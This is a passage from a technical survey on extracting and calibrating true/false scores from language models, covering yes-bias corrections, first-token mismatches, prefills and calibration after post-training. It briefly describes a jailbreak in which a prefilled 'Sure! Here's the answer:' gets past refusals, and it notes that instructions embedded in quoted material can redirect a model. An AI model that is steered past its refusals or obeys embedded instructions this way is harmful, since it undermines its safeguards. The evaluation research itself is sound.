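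Label swapping doesn't remove a preference for the meaning "true". A model that tends to agree will choose A when A means true and B when B means true. Reversing the question targets this tendency. The user asks "Is it true that Riga is in Latvia?" and "Is it false that Riga is in Latvia?", and takes the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" each time. If the two results are $r_{\text{true}}$ and $r_{\text{false}}$,

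$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}}}{2}, \qquad \text{yes-bias} = \frac{r_{\text{true}} + r_{\text{false}}}{2}$$

If the results are 2.5 and 1.1, the model favours "Yes" both times, which is contradictory. The formulas split these results into a yes-bias of 1.8 and a score of 0.7 in favour of the statement being true.

The method depends on the model processing the word "false" properly. If the model ignores that word, both questions give 2.5 and the corrected score is zero, even if the model distinguishes true from false statements well when asked the normal way. This is worth checking by testing whether reversing the question reverses the ranking of statements already known to be true or false.

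### Subtracting the score of a content-free prompt

Zhao and colleagues propose a correction that needs no labelled statements. They put a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the statement would go and record the model's answer. An unbiased model should give both labels the same probability, so any difference estimates the bias of the prompt. If $x_0$ is the content-free input,

$$\text{corrected score} = s(x) - s(x_0)$$

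Their own version divides each label's probability by its probability after the content-free input and picks the label with the larger result, which gives the same verdict. Holtzman and colleagues similarly divide by the probability after a neutral phrase to correct for rare wording.

In their example, the model was given a prompt with one negative and one positive review, and it assigned "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, a score of 0.48. A new review with a 58% probability scores 0.32. Subtracting the "N/A" score gives −0.16, which changes the verdict from positive to negative.

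The correction cancels several biases at once. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end and words common in the training data. In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, the model predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". For the correction, they averaged the results for "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker, because any single meaningless input can have its own peculiarities. Across their tasks, the correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

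The correction subtracts the same number from every score, so it can't change the ranking of statements under one prompt. That number serves as an estimate of the right threshold. If "N/A" scored 1.4 in the opening example, all six verdicts would be right, but if it scored 0.5, two of the three false statements would still count as true. "N/A" also contains no claim, so its score can't measure a tendency to accept claims.

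### Models that affirm whatever answer they are shown

That tendency matters most for P(True), because its prompt always proposes an answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call it suggestibility. In their example, a model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan might assign 60% probability to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They point out that this isn't necessarily irrational, because someone suggesting a particular year may be some evidence for it. But the two probabilities can't both be right as estimates of his year of birth.

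To test whether models are more suggestible when they know less, Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions. The model produced ten candidate answers to each question and then judged each one separately. If the answers exclude each other, the ten probabilities should add up to at most 1. The total was often higher, and its mean and median were greater for questions the model had answered wrongly than for those it had answered correctly. Some wrongly answered questions had a total near zero, which suggests that the model rejected all the candidates it was unsure of, but others had very large totals.

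This bias varies with the question, so a fixed threshold can't remove it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin instead divide the probability of the main answer by the total for all the candidates:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\big(1, \sum_{c} f(c)\big)}$$

If three possible birth years get 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, dividing by their total of 1.5 lowers the first year's score to 0.4. The method never divides by less than 1, so it doesn't raise scores when the model gives every candidate a low one. Since candidates may overlap in meaning, another language model estimates which ones repeat or contradict each other. The method then gives less weight to candidates that repeat others or don't contradict the main answer.

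Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, measured the effect of a simpler correction. They compared each answer with the other options of a multiple-choice question, or with four alternatives if the question was open-ended, and applied a softmax to the P(True) values:

$$\text{normalised } P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{P(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{P(k)/\tau}}$$

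The sum runs over the answer *a* and its alternatives. The results for Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 questions about school maths, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions were:

| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) on its own | 0.161 | 0.673 |
| Normalised, τ = 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.685 |
| Normalised, τ = 0.7 | 0.065 | 0.694 |
| Normalised, τ = 1.5 | 0.169 | 0.658 |

At the best setting of τ, the calibration error fell by 60%, but AUROC rose by only 0.021. At τ = 1.5, both measures were worse than without the correction. Much of the gain in calibration therefore depends on choosing τ well, and removing suggestibility doesn't entirely explain it. The best value also differed between models, from 0.7 to 3.0. For one further model, Qwen 2.5 3B, the normalised score did worse than the confidence given in the model's reply, whatever the temperature.

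Both corrections extend the matched pair to include several false versions. They reduce the effect of a model's general tendency to agree, but if the model favours a particular wrong answer over the right one, that wrong answer still scores higher.

### The dispute over grammaticality

Linguists disagree about how much a paired comparison proves. Dentella and colleagues concluded from the yes-bias and the unstable answers that the models they tested had not learned the relevant rules of grammar. On the same sentences, 80 native speakers were much more accurate about ungrammatical examples and gave more consistent answers than the models. The models' defenders replied that asking for a judgement was the wrong test.

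Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared measuring the probabilities of sentences directly with prompting a model to judge them. They took sentence pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They also asked the model whether each sentence was a good sentence of English and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In a third test, they put both sentences in the prompt and asked the model to choose one by answering 1 or 2.

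The tests used 735 sentence pairs and six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three from the GPT-3 family. The probability of the sentence itself gave the best results. Every model that performed above chance did better when the prompt contained both sentences than when it contained only one, but sentence probabilities still gave better results. Both methods compared the same pair in the two-sentence version, so having a second sentence for comparison doesn't fully explain the advantage of sentence probabilities.

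Hu and Levy count a comparison of "Yes" and "No" as prompting, even though they read it from log-probabilities. Truth scores therefore belong to the group of methods that did worse in their study, although their title might seem to favour these scores over written answers. To answer "Yes" or "No", a model has to apply what it has learned to a sentence and connect the result to the question, and a failure at either step produces the same wrong score.

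Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, applied this approach to the sentences of Dentella and colleagues. They wrote a counterpart for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then compared the probabilities of the two. The models' accuracy was at or near 100% for every type of sentence except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "the manuscript that the student was studying". People scored only 47.1% on that type. The difference in probability between the two sentences also predicted how many people accepted a sentence, with a correlation of about 0.7 in magnitude.

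Hu and colleagues also repeated the prompted test with the exact instructions given to the human participants, which asked for C if a sentence was correct and N if it was not. The yes-bias disappeared in every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the human participants, but davinci3 stayed near chance with this prompt even without the bias.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that the comparison credits models with an ability they don't show. Human participants had judged one sentence at a time, and whether a sentence breaks a rule doesn't depend on the sentence it is compared with. If probability reflects grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best threshold they found in Hu and colleagues' data gave accuracies of only 0.60 for davinci2 and 0.58 for davinci3, about the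 same as in the original prompted test. They also criticise how Hu and colleagues coded the new answers. When one model continued a sentence with "Karen C", Hu and colleagues counted the final C as a verdict of "correct".

A sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on its grammar, and this is the best answer to the threshold argument. A grammatical sentence about an unusual event can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical one about an everyday event. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) develops this into a theory. It predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair will be correlated, because both depend on roughly the same message, and that the difference between them will correlate with human judgements. Under this theory, we would expect the heavy overlap that Leivada and colleagues found even from a model with perfect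 grammar. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) had already warned that the probability of a single sentence can't measure acceptability without some form of normalisation.

This answers the claim that poor separation proves a model lacks the knowledge, but not the complaint about single judgements. Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's probabilities over sentences as its competence and its response to a prompt as its performance, much as people can know a language but make slips. They cite the linguist Roni Katzir for the opposite view, that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People may recover from a slip if they have more time, whereas a model computes the same distribution whenever it gets the same text.

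Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the test is clear. A difference within pairs shows that the model's output depends on the feature that changes, but not that the model can reliably flag one bad sentence when a user asks about it. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) found that models, especially smaller ones, still struggle with explicit judgements. When asked to compare two sentences, models typically began by paraphrasing them, which often hid the feature that mattered.

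The same distinction applies to truth. A user who wants a verdict on one claim has no known true version to compare it with, so the relevant test is accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance. Matched pairs are the fairer test for a researcher who wants to know whether a model's output is sensitive to a fact at all, because topic and wording can also affect truth scores, though less than they affect sentence probabilities.

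### Differences within a pair

A matched pair of statements controls only for the features that the two share. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) stresses that sentence length and word frequency need careful control. Length matters most when the score is the probability of the whole sentence. For example, replacing "Latvia" with "Papua New Guinea" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" makes the sentence longer as well as false.

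The familiarity of names is harder to control. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ by one word, but Sydney is more famous and many people think it is the capital. A model that favours well-known names could get this pair wrong even if it gets most capitals right. If the true answers in a dataset are usually the more famous ones, the same preference raises pair accuracy without any knowledge of capitals.

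Crossing two facts removes part of this confound. Riga is in Latvia and Tallinn is in Estonia, and exchanging the countries produces two false statements from the same words:

$$\big[s(\text{Riga, Latvia}) + s(\text{Tallinn, Estonia})\big] - \big[s(\text{Riga, Estonia}) + s(\text{Tallinn, Latvia})\big]$$

Each city and each country appears once among the true statements and once among the false ones, so a general preference for any of these names cancels out. This leaves the association between a city and its country, which could reflect knowledge of where Riga is, or just how often the two names appear together in the training text. Both usually favour the true statement, so common misconceptions make a useful extra test, because the familiar combination of words is then the false one.

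## Where the score and the written answer disagree

A truth score corrected for yes-bias or a preference for certain letters can still disagree with what the model writes. A model can give "True" the higher score and then write that the statement is false, or give no verdict. Long reasoning is one cause, but many disagreements arise in replies of a sentence or two. Sometimes the software misreads the reply, or the score comes from a position where the model was about to write something other than a verdict.

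### Getting a verdict out of the text

The strictest way to get a verdict from a reply is to require a fixed format, such as "Answer:" followed by one letter. Pattern matching, which searches the reply for phrases such as "The answer is", gives the model more freedom. A second language model can also extract the verdict, either a general model acting as a judge or a smaller one trained only for extraction.

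Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared such methods with human readers. Eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from a corrected version of MMLU, and four people recorded which option each of 1,000 replies had chosen, if any. The table gives the agreement with these readers as Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

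| Method | No format given | Reasoning requested | Format dictated | Solved examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token score | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Trained extractor (xFinder-Llama) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the prompt dictated the format, pattern matching and the extractor did almost as well as a person, and pattern matching found no answer in only 0.6% of replies. When the models wrote freely, it found no answer in 5.5% of the replies to prompts with no set format and 8.2% of those with reasoning. A benchmark that counts such replies as wrong makes the model look worse than it is.

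Dictating the format also lowered accuracy. Measured with the trained extractor, the models' average accuracy was 59.7% when they wrote freely and 58.0% with a dictated format, and the gap was wider on science and maths questions (46.1% and 43.6%). Pattern matching missed so many of the free replies that it showed almost no difference (57.8% and 57.7%).

Opinion questions are harder still, because models hedge and refuse. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that simple string matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of replies to survey questions. A 7-billion-parameter model identified it in 35% of replies without examples, 72% with four examples, and 99% after training on 1,000 labelled replies.

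Trained extractors make their own mistakes, such as accepting an answer from a reply that contradicts itself. One reply in Molfese and colleagues' data explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended "Answer: B. Africa". Human readers recorded no valid answer for such replies, but the extractor accepted the final letter. The researchers then built 1,000 replies whose last line contradicted their reasoning and 1,000 that argued for several options. The better of two extractors flagged only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second. A hurried user would arguably take the last line as the answer, but that doesn't settle how to score a reply that declares four different options correct.

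An extractor may also answer the question itself, so that the measured accuracy is partly the extractor's rather than the tested model's. When a reply to an MMLU question did not commit to an option, the extractor xFinder-Llama still named one in up to 58.9% of cases. Of the options it named, 68.2% were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

General-purpose models can be fairly reliable judges. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which tests how well models recall facts, the judge agreed with labels checked by the researchers on 93% of sampled replies. It erred mostly by rejecting correct answers.

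### When the reply opens with something else

If a reply generated by greedy decoding opens with an answer word, that word had the highest log-probability of all the answer words, so the score and the text agree at that point. They can differ only if the reply opens with some other token, uses the answer word in another sense, or later contradicts its first word.

In *MORABLES*, a test in which models match fables to their morals, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) found that reading the first written token and comparing the option probabilities gave equivalent results. Their prompt contained a solved example and asked for the letter of an option. But the two methods can agree on a wrong answer, and reading the text doesn't remove a bias towards "yes". When the researchers presented each moral as a true-or-false question, Mistral 7B accepted 96.9% of the correct morals, and its published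 precision implies that it also accepted about 84% of the wrong ones.

Chatbots often don't begin a reply with their answer. In an example from Wang, Ma and colleagues, a survey question asks how much the respondent worries about a terrorist attack. C was the most probable option letter at the start of the reply, but the model wrote "Sure! Here's my response:" and then chose A.

One study measured how often the option with the highest first-token probability differs from the written answer. It tested six models from 2023, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral, on 414 survey questions with the options in ten different orders. The two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Many of the mismatches came from refusals, since the smallest model refused about half the questions.

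Asking for a reply that starts with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models. Showing the format with a sample question worked less well. The sample's answer was "C", and in the largest Llama 2 model, C then had the highest first-token score about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the single-letter instruction. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

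A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared how stable the two readings were when the prompt changed slightly. The next table gives results on MMLU. The last two columns show how much the answer varied when the order of the options changed, measured as entropy, where zero means the same answer every time.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text | Variation, first token | Variation, text |
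|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Typos and swapped words produced the same pattern. Scoring a later token helped only slightly, even though Llama 2's responses always began with a space and Gemma's usually began by repeating "Answer:". For the two models with a mismatch above 50%, the text answers were also less biased toward particular letters than the first-token scores, even after those scores were corrected for that bias.

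Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios. The first-token method still returned a letter for each question, so anyone who looked only at the letters would not have known that the model had refused.

These mismatch rates describe old models and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The link between mismatch and quality is likely to last. Mistral usually opened with the option letter, and its first-token score was about as accurate and stable as its text. The score depends on the model being about to give its verdict, but it isn't inherently worse than the text.

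Newer models can make the contrast sharper. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that when the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B solves school maths problems, it gives its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most probable about 3 in ten million. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.995 as the first token, all the answer words together can have at most 0.005.

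### A model that answers a different question

The reply can also begin with an answer to a different question. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied a prompt that contains two questions. The prompt starts with a short note about a passage, followed by a multiple-choice question about the passage that ends "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." It then asks how many out of 100 readers who had only the note would answer that question correctly. The permitted replies to this second question are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

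In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability that rounds to 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of 5.36 × 10⁻¹². When the model wrote freely, it produced "A" and then "50" on the next line. It answered the quoted question before making its forecast, but the scorer took the forecast from the start of the reply.

Renormalising scales the probabilities of the permitted answers to sum to 1, which hides how small their original total (the option mass) was. The token "5", which begins "50", had a probability of 5.27 × 10⁻¹². That is 98% of the total for the permitted numbers, so after renormalising the model appears almost certain that the answer is 50. Corrections such as subtracting the score of a content-free prompt don't help, because they also compare only the permitted options.

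In 118 of 120 prompts like the example, the most probable token was an answer letter, and it was never a permitted number. Half the prompts contained a note about an unrelated passage, which gave the model no answer to copy, but a letter was still the most probable token in 58 of those 60.

Guo and colleagues then gave 64 prompts to each of several models and recorded the median option mass, here the total probability of the first tokens of the permitted numbers. The last column shows the effect of the prefill "Out of 100 such readers, about", which makes a number the natural next token.

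| Model | Option mass | Prompts with a letter as top token | Option mass after prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 98% | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% | 1.000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 98% | 0.933 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% | 0.991 |
| Falcon 7B | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.532 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.39 | 72% | 0.888 |

Some rows have a cause other than the quoted question. The chat templates of Mistral and Falcon end without a space, so these models often begin their output with a space or a line break. Adding the missing space made a digit the most likely next token for nearly every prompt.

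To find out what triggered the letters, the researchers deleted only the quoted question's closing instruction. The share of prompts where a letter ranked first fell to zero for the three Qwen3 models and to 1.6% for SmolLM2 and Mistral. Phi-3 still ranked a letter first in half the prompts until the researchers also removed the list of options. Deleting the list but keeping the instruction had much less effect. The Qwen3 models and SmolLM2 still ranked a letter first in 67% to 89% of prompts.

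The instruction therefore matters more than the presence of a quiz question. When the researchers replaced it with "Translate the passage into French", six of seven models carried out the translation in 22% to 97% of their replies. Any prompt that asks for a verdict on quoted material carries a similar risk if the material contains instructions.

The prefill also improved the forecasts. The same model had tried to answer each question from the note alone, so its forecasts could be checked against whether it succeeded. Over 240 passages, the average AUROC of the three Qwen3 models was 0.493 at the start of the reply, indistinguishable from guessing, and 0.615 after the prefill. The options and the renormalisation were the same in both cases, so the gain came from moving the scored position. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, from 0.045 to 0.199, excludes zero but is wide.

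An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. The Brier score after the prefill was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 0.5. The repaired score measured what it was meant to measure, but the models weren't very good at the task.

Deleting the quoted instruction raised the Qwen3 models' option mass above 0.9998, as high as the prefill did, but their average AUROC was only 0.565, so a high option mass does not guarantee a good ranking. Reading the number that the model wrote did even worse, with an average AUROC of 0.536 over the Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B, against 0.613 for the score after a prefill. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages, and a single written number discards the small differences in probability that made the score useful.

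### A P(True) score no better than chance

The same fault affects a widely used implementation of P(True). Guo and colleagues examined the version in LM-Polygraph, a library that enables it in 23 of its 30 bundled evaluation configurations. For MMLU, the prompt contains the exam question with its instruction to reply with only a letter, then the model's own answer, then a question about whether this answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The implementation reads the probability of the word "True" at the start of the reply.

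Two parts of the prompt can lead the model to write something other than "True" or "False". The quoted instruction calls for a letter from A to D, and the list of options makes "(A" a more likely continuation than "True". For each of the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning switched off, the median combined probability of "True" and "False" on 500 MMLU questions was at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Guo and colleagues compared several ways of reading the same judgement, on MMLU and on 500 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA. These are the average AUROCs for telling the models' correct answers from their wrong ones:

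| What the scorer reads | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" (library default) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| The same, with the quoted instruction deleted | 0.587 | 0.731 |
| "(A" against "(B" at the same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "True" against "False" at the same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" against "B" after the prefill "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The default was no better than guessing on MMLU and slightly worse than guessing on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-4B, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.185, so the model's wrong answers usually scored higher than its correct ones. The prefill raised the AUROC to 0.884.

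Not every model needed prefilling. Llama 3 8B scored 0.659 on MMLU by default and 0.597 with prefilling, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But larger models also assign very little probability to the answer words. In Qwen2.5 72B, the median total probability of "True" and "False" on MMLU was about one in a million.

Comparing "True" with "False" at the original position worked about as well as the prefill, although both words were extremely improbable there. The reason becomes clear if we write *M* for the option mass and *R* for the renormalised score:

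$$\ln P(\text{True}) = \ln M + \ln R$$

The library's default includes both terms. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, *R* alone had an AUROC of 0.674, so the balance between the two words reflected whether the answer was correct. But *M*, the option mass, had an AUROC of 0.353 because it tended to be lower when the answer was correct. One plausible reason is that a model with high confidence in its answer puts even more probability on the exam letter, which leaves less for "True" and "False". *M* therefore counteracted *R* in the default score, and renormalising removed *M*.

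So a low option mass doesn't always ruin a ranking. Guo and colleagues found another example in multiple-choice questions with options A to D. Adding a space before each letter reduced the median option mass to below 10⁻¹¹ in one test with Qwen3-4B, yet the model's choice stayed the same in 96% of cases. In the forecasting task, by contrast, the renormalised score at the original position was no better than chance. The option mass was tiny in all these cases, so a low value can indicate a problem, but checking whether the ranking is still reliable requires examples with known answers.

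Software that reads only the text can make a similar mistake. In some configurations of OpenCompass, an evaluation suite, a judge model reads an exam question with its lettered options and writes A if a proposed answer is correct or B if it is wrong. OpenCompass takes the first A or B in the reply as the verdict. Guo and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B as the judge with the exam options in two orders. The judge made 44 errors in 500 calls when the exam question's correct letter was also the letter for the wrong verdict, but only one when they moved the correct exam answer to C or D.

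### Prefill as a repair, and its cost

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested prefills on eight open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to stop models from opening with a word that isn't an option, or with an "A" that only begins a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C". Their standard prefill was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

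Without a prefill (text placed at the start of the model's answer), the most probable first token of Llama 3.1 8B was a valid option letter in only 9.5% of MMLU questions. With the prefill, the share was 99.3%, and accuracy based on that token rose from 6.4% to 64.0%. The usual first-token score compares only the option letters, and by that measure accuracy rose only from 63.1% to 68.4%, so the ranking of the letters was largely intact without the prefill. In Gemma 2 9B it was not, and the prefill raised the same measure from 33.9% to 72.1%.

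Over 14 benchmarks, the prefill's average gain in accuracy ranged from 1.8 percentage points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. The prefill also usually improved calibration, and it generally worked better than telling the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options.

There were exceptions. Gemma 7B's accuracy on Moral Stories, a test of everyday moral choices, fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. Phi-4 still began its answer with a valid letter on only 41.2% of MMLU questions. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models pick when given a free choice, one prefilled Mistral model assigned the valid answers a combined probability below 1 in 10,000.

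The main drawback of a prefill is that it can force a verdict the model would not otherwise have given. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted the technique from an attack on safety training, in which a user starts the model's reply with words such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" so that it complies with a request it would normally refuse. A prefill can also make a model choose an answer letter for a moral question it would have refused to judge, or answer "true" or "false" when it would have objected that the city in a statement doesn't exist.

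Prefilling can hide how often a model would not have given a number. In Guo and colleagues' data, when Llama 3 8B answered the forecasting prompt freely, 124 of its 240 replies were prose with none of the permitted numbers. Prefilled scoring produces a number for all 240. Those numbers may be useful, but a user of the model would have seen one in fewer than half the replies.

A prefill can also change the content of an answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer to questions they had got wrong, and many then completed the answer correctly. That token is a strong hint. A neutral prefill such as "The statement is" doesn't give one, but adding "clearly" to it favours one answer over the other.

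The exact wording of a neutral prefill may matter less. In Guo and colleagues' forecasting task, the average AUROC was 0.6145 with the single word "Number:" and 0.6156 with the full phrase about the readers. Trying two wordings is still sensible, as is reporting how often the model gives a verdict without any prefill.

### Checking a score before using it

Guo and colleagues recommend a series of checks, most of which need no labelled data and only a small sample of prompts:

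1. Add up the probabilities of the answer words at the scored position. A median option mass below 0.5 means that, in at least half the prompts, the model is more likely to write something else. If a provider returns only the 20 most probable tokens and no answer word is among them, that is already a warning.
2. Look at the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. "Sure" points to a preamble, an exam letter to a quoted question and a bare space to a formatting problem.
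3. Let the model continue freely from the same position and read some of the replies. This shows whether an "A" is a verdict or the start of a sentence, and whether the model would rather refuse.
4. Check that the answer words begin with different tokens in the actual prompt. With a leading space, "(A)" and "(B)" began with the same token in all 11 models that Guo and colleagues checked, while "yes" and "no" did not.

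The fourth check can catch a fault that the first misses. In one published prompt for rating summaries from 1 to 5, adding a space before each number raised the option mass in Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five options then began with the same space token, so the first-token score was identical for every summary.

Adding a prefill changes the position being scored, so all four checks need to be repeated with the prefill in place. Even if they find no problems, the score still has to separate true statements from false ones on a set with known answers.

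## Whether the size of the score tracks the chance of being right

A score that separates true statements from false ones can still be misleading as a probability. AUROC measures only whether true statements tend to score higher than false ones, while calibration requires that statements scored 0.8 are true about 80% of the time.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, measured both for five open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model picked an answer to a multiple-choice question, and a second prompt asked it whether that answer was correct. The score was P(True), renormalised over several spellings of "True" and "False". The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Four of the results show that a score can pass either test and fail the other:

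| Model and test | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.759 | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.886 | 0.239 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 0.608 | 0.073 | 0.242 | 0.249 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.363 | 0.591 | 0.552 | 0.195 |

The last column shows the result of ignoring the score and always giving the model's overall accuracy as the chance of being right. For an accuracy *a*, this result is *a*(1 − *a*).

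Qwen's scores ranked right answers above wrong ones very well, but its probabilities were so far off that its Brier score was hardly better than that of the constant prediction. On TruthfulQA, Phi-2's probabilities roughly matched the observed frequencies but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. TinyLlama's wrong answers usually scored higher than its correct ones.

Ranking is enough for some purposes. If a user keeps only the half of Qwen's ARC-Challenge answers with the highest P(True), the error rate falls from 39.8% to 12.1%. Calibration matters when a decision depends on the number itself, for example when someone weighs a 20% chance of error against the consequences of a mistake.

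### Why next-token training produces calibrated probabilities

During pretraining, the model's loss, or penalty, is the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose a fraction *p* of some group of statements is true, and the model gives "True" a probability *q* for each of them. If the next word is always the correct verdict, the average penalty is

$$L(q) = -\,p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

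The average penalty is lowest when the model's probability, *q*, equals the share of statements that are true, *p*. If 60% of the statements are true and the model gives each a 0.7 probability of being true, the average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the penalty to 0.673, so training pushes the model toward 0.6.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) build a theory on this idea. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of a certain simple kind, such as "whenever the confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%", would reduce its loss. They then assume that a model learns any improvement this easy during pretraining, which is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

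The theory also requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This is trivial for a one-word verdict, because the model already computes that probability at the scored position. It is much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation.

To test the theory on open-ended questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. For a one-token verdict, this share approaches the token's probability as the number of samples grows, so true-or-false scores are a special case. In more than 650 experiments on maths and factual questions, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated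 than less accurate ones.

The loss rewards predicting the training text, even when that text is false. If most web pages repeat a misconception, training rewards giving the misconception a high probability. A model can also be calibrated on average over all its training text but badly calibrated on a particular dataset, so the theory applies only if its assumption holds for each dataset separately.

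### How further training pushes the score towards 0 and 1

Reinforcement learning usually has a different objective. According to *RL-ARC* (2026), which proposes a training method for better calibration, the standard reward for reasoning tasks depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose "True" has a 60% chance of being correct and the model writes it with probability *q*. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

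$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

This keeps rising until *q* reaches 1, whereas the next-token loss would be lowest at 0.6. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps the probability below 1, but training still pushes it towards 1. The resulting probability reflects which answer the model chooses more than how likely that answer is to be right.

Preference training can have a similar effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained on example responses with the ordinary next-token loss, and one that had also been through preference training. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since only preference training used a loss that doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

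Reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration. *RL-ARC* includes the Brier score in the reward, so a model gets the highest reward only if its answer is correct and the confidence it states in words is appropriate. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to give calibrated probabilities when choosing among options. On 7,800 test items, these models had lower calibration errors than three existing systems, which were all overconfident and had errors of 8.9 to 19.3 percentage points.

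OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had already documented in 2023 that calibration got worse after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect on six newer models. They used MMLU and scored all four options of each question, first by the probability of the answer letters and then by P(True). The table gives the calibration errors:

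| Model | Letters, base | Letters, tuned | P(True), base | P(True), tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.027 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.164 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.021 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.318 |

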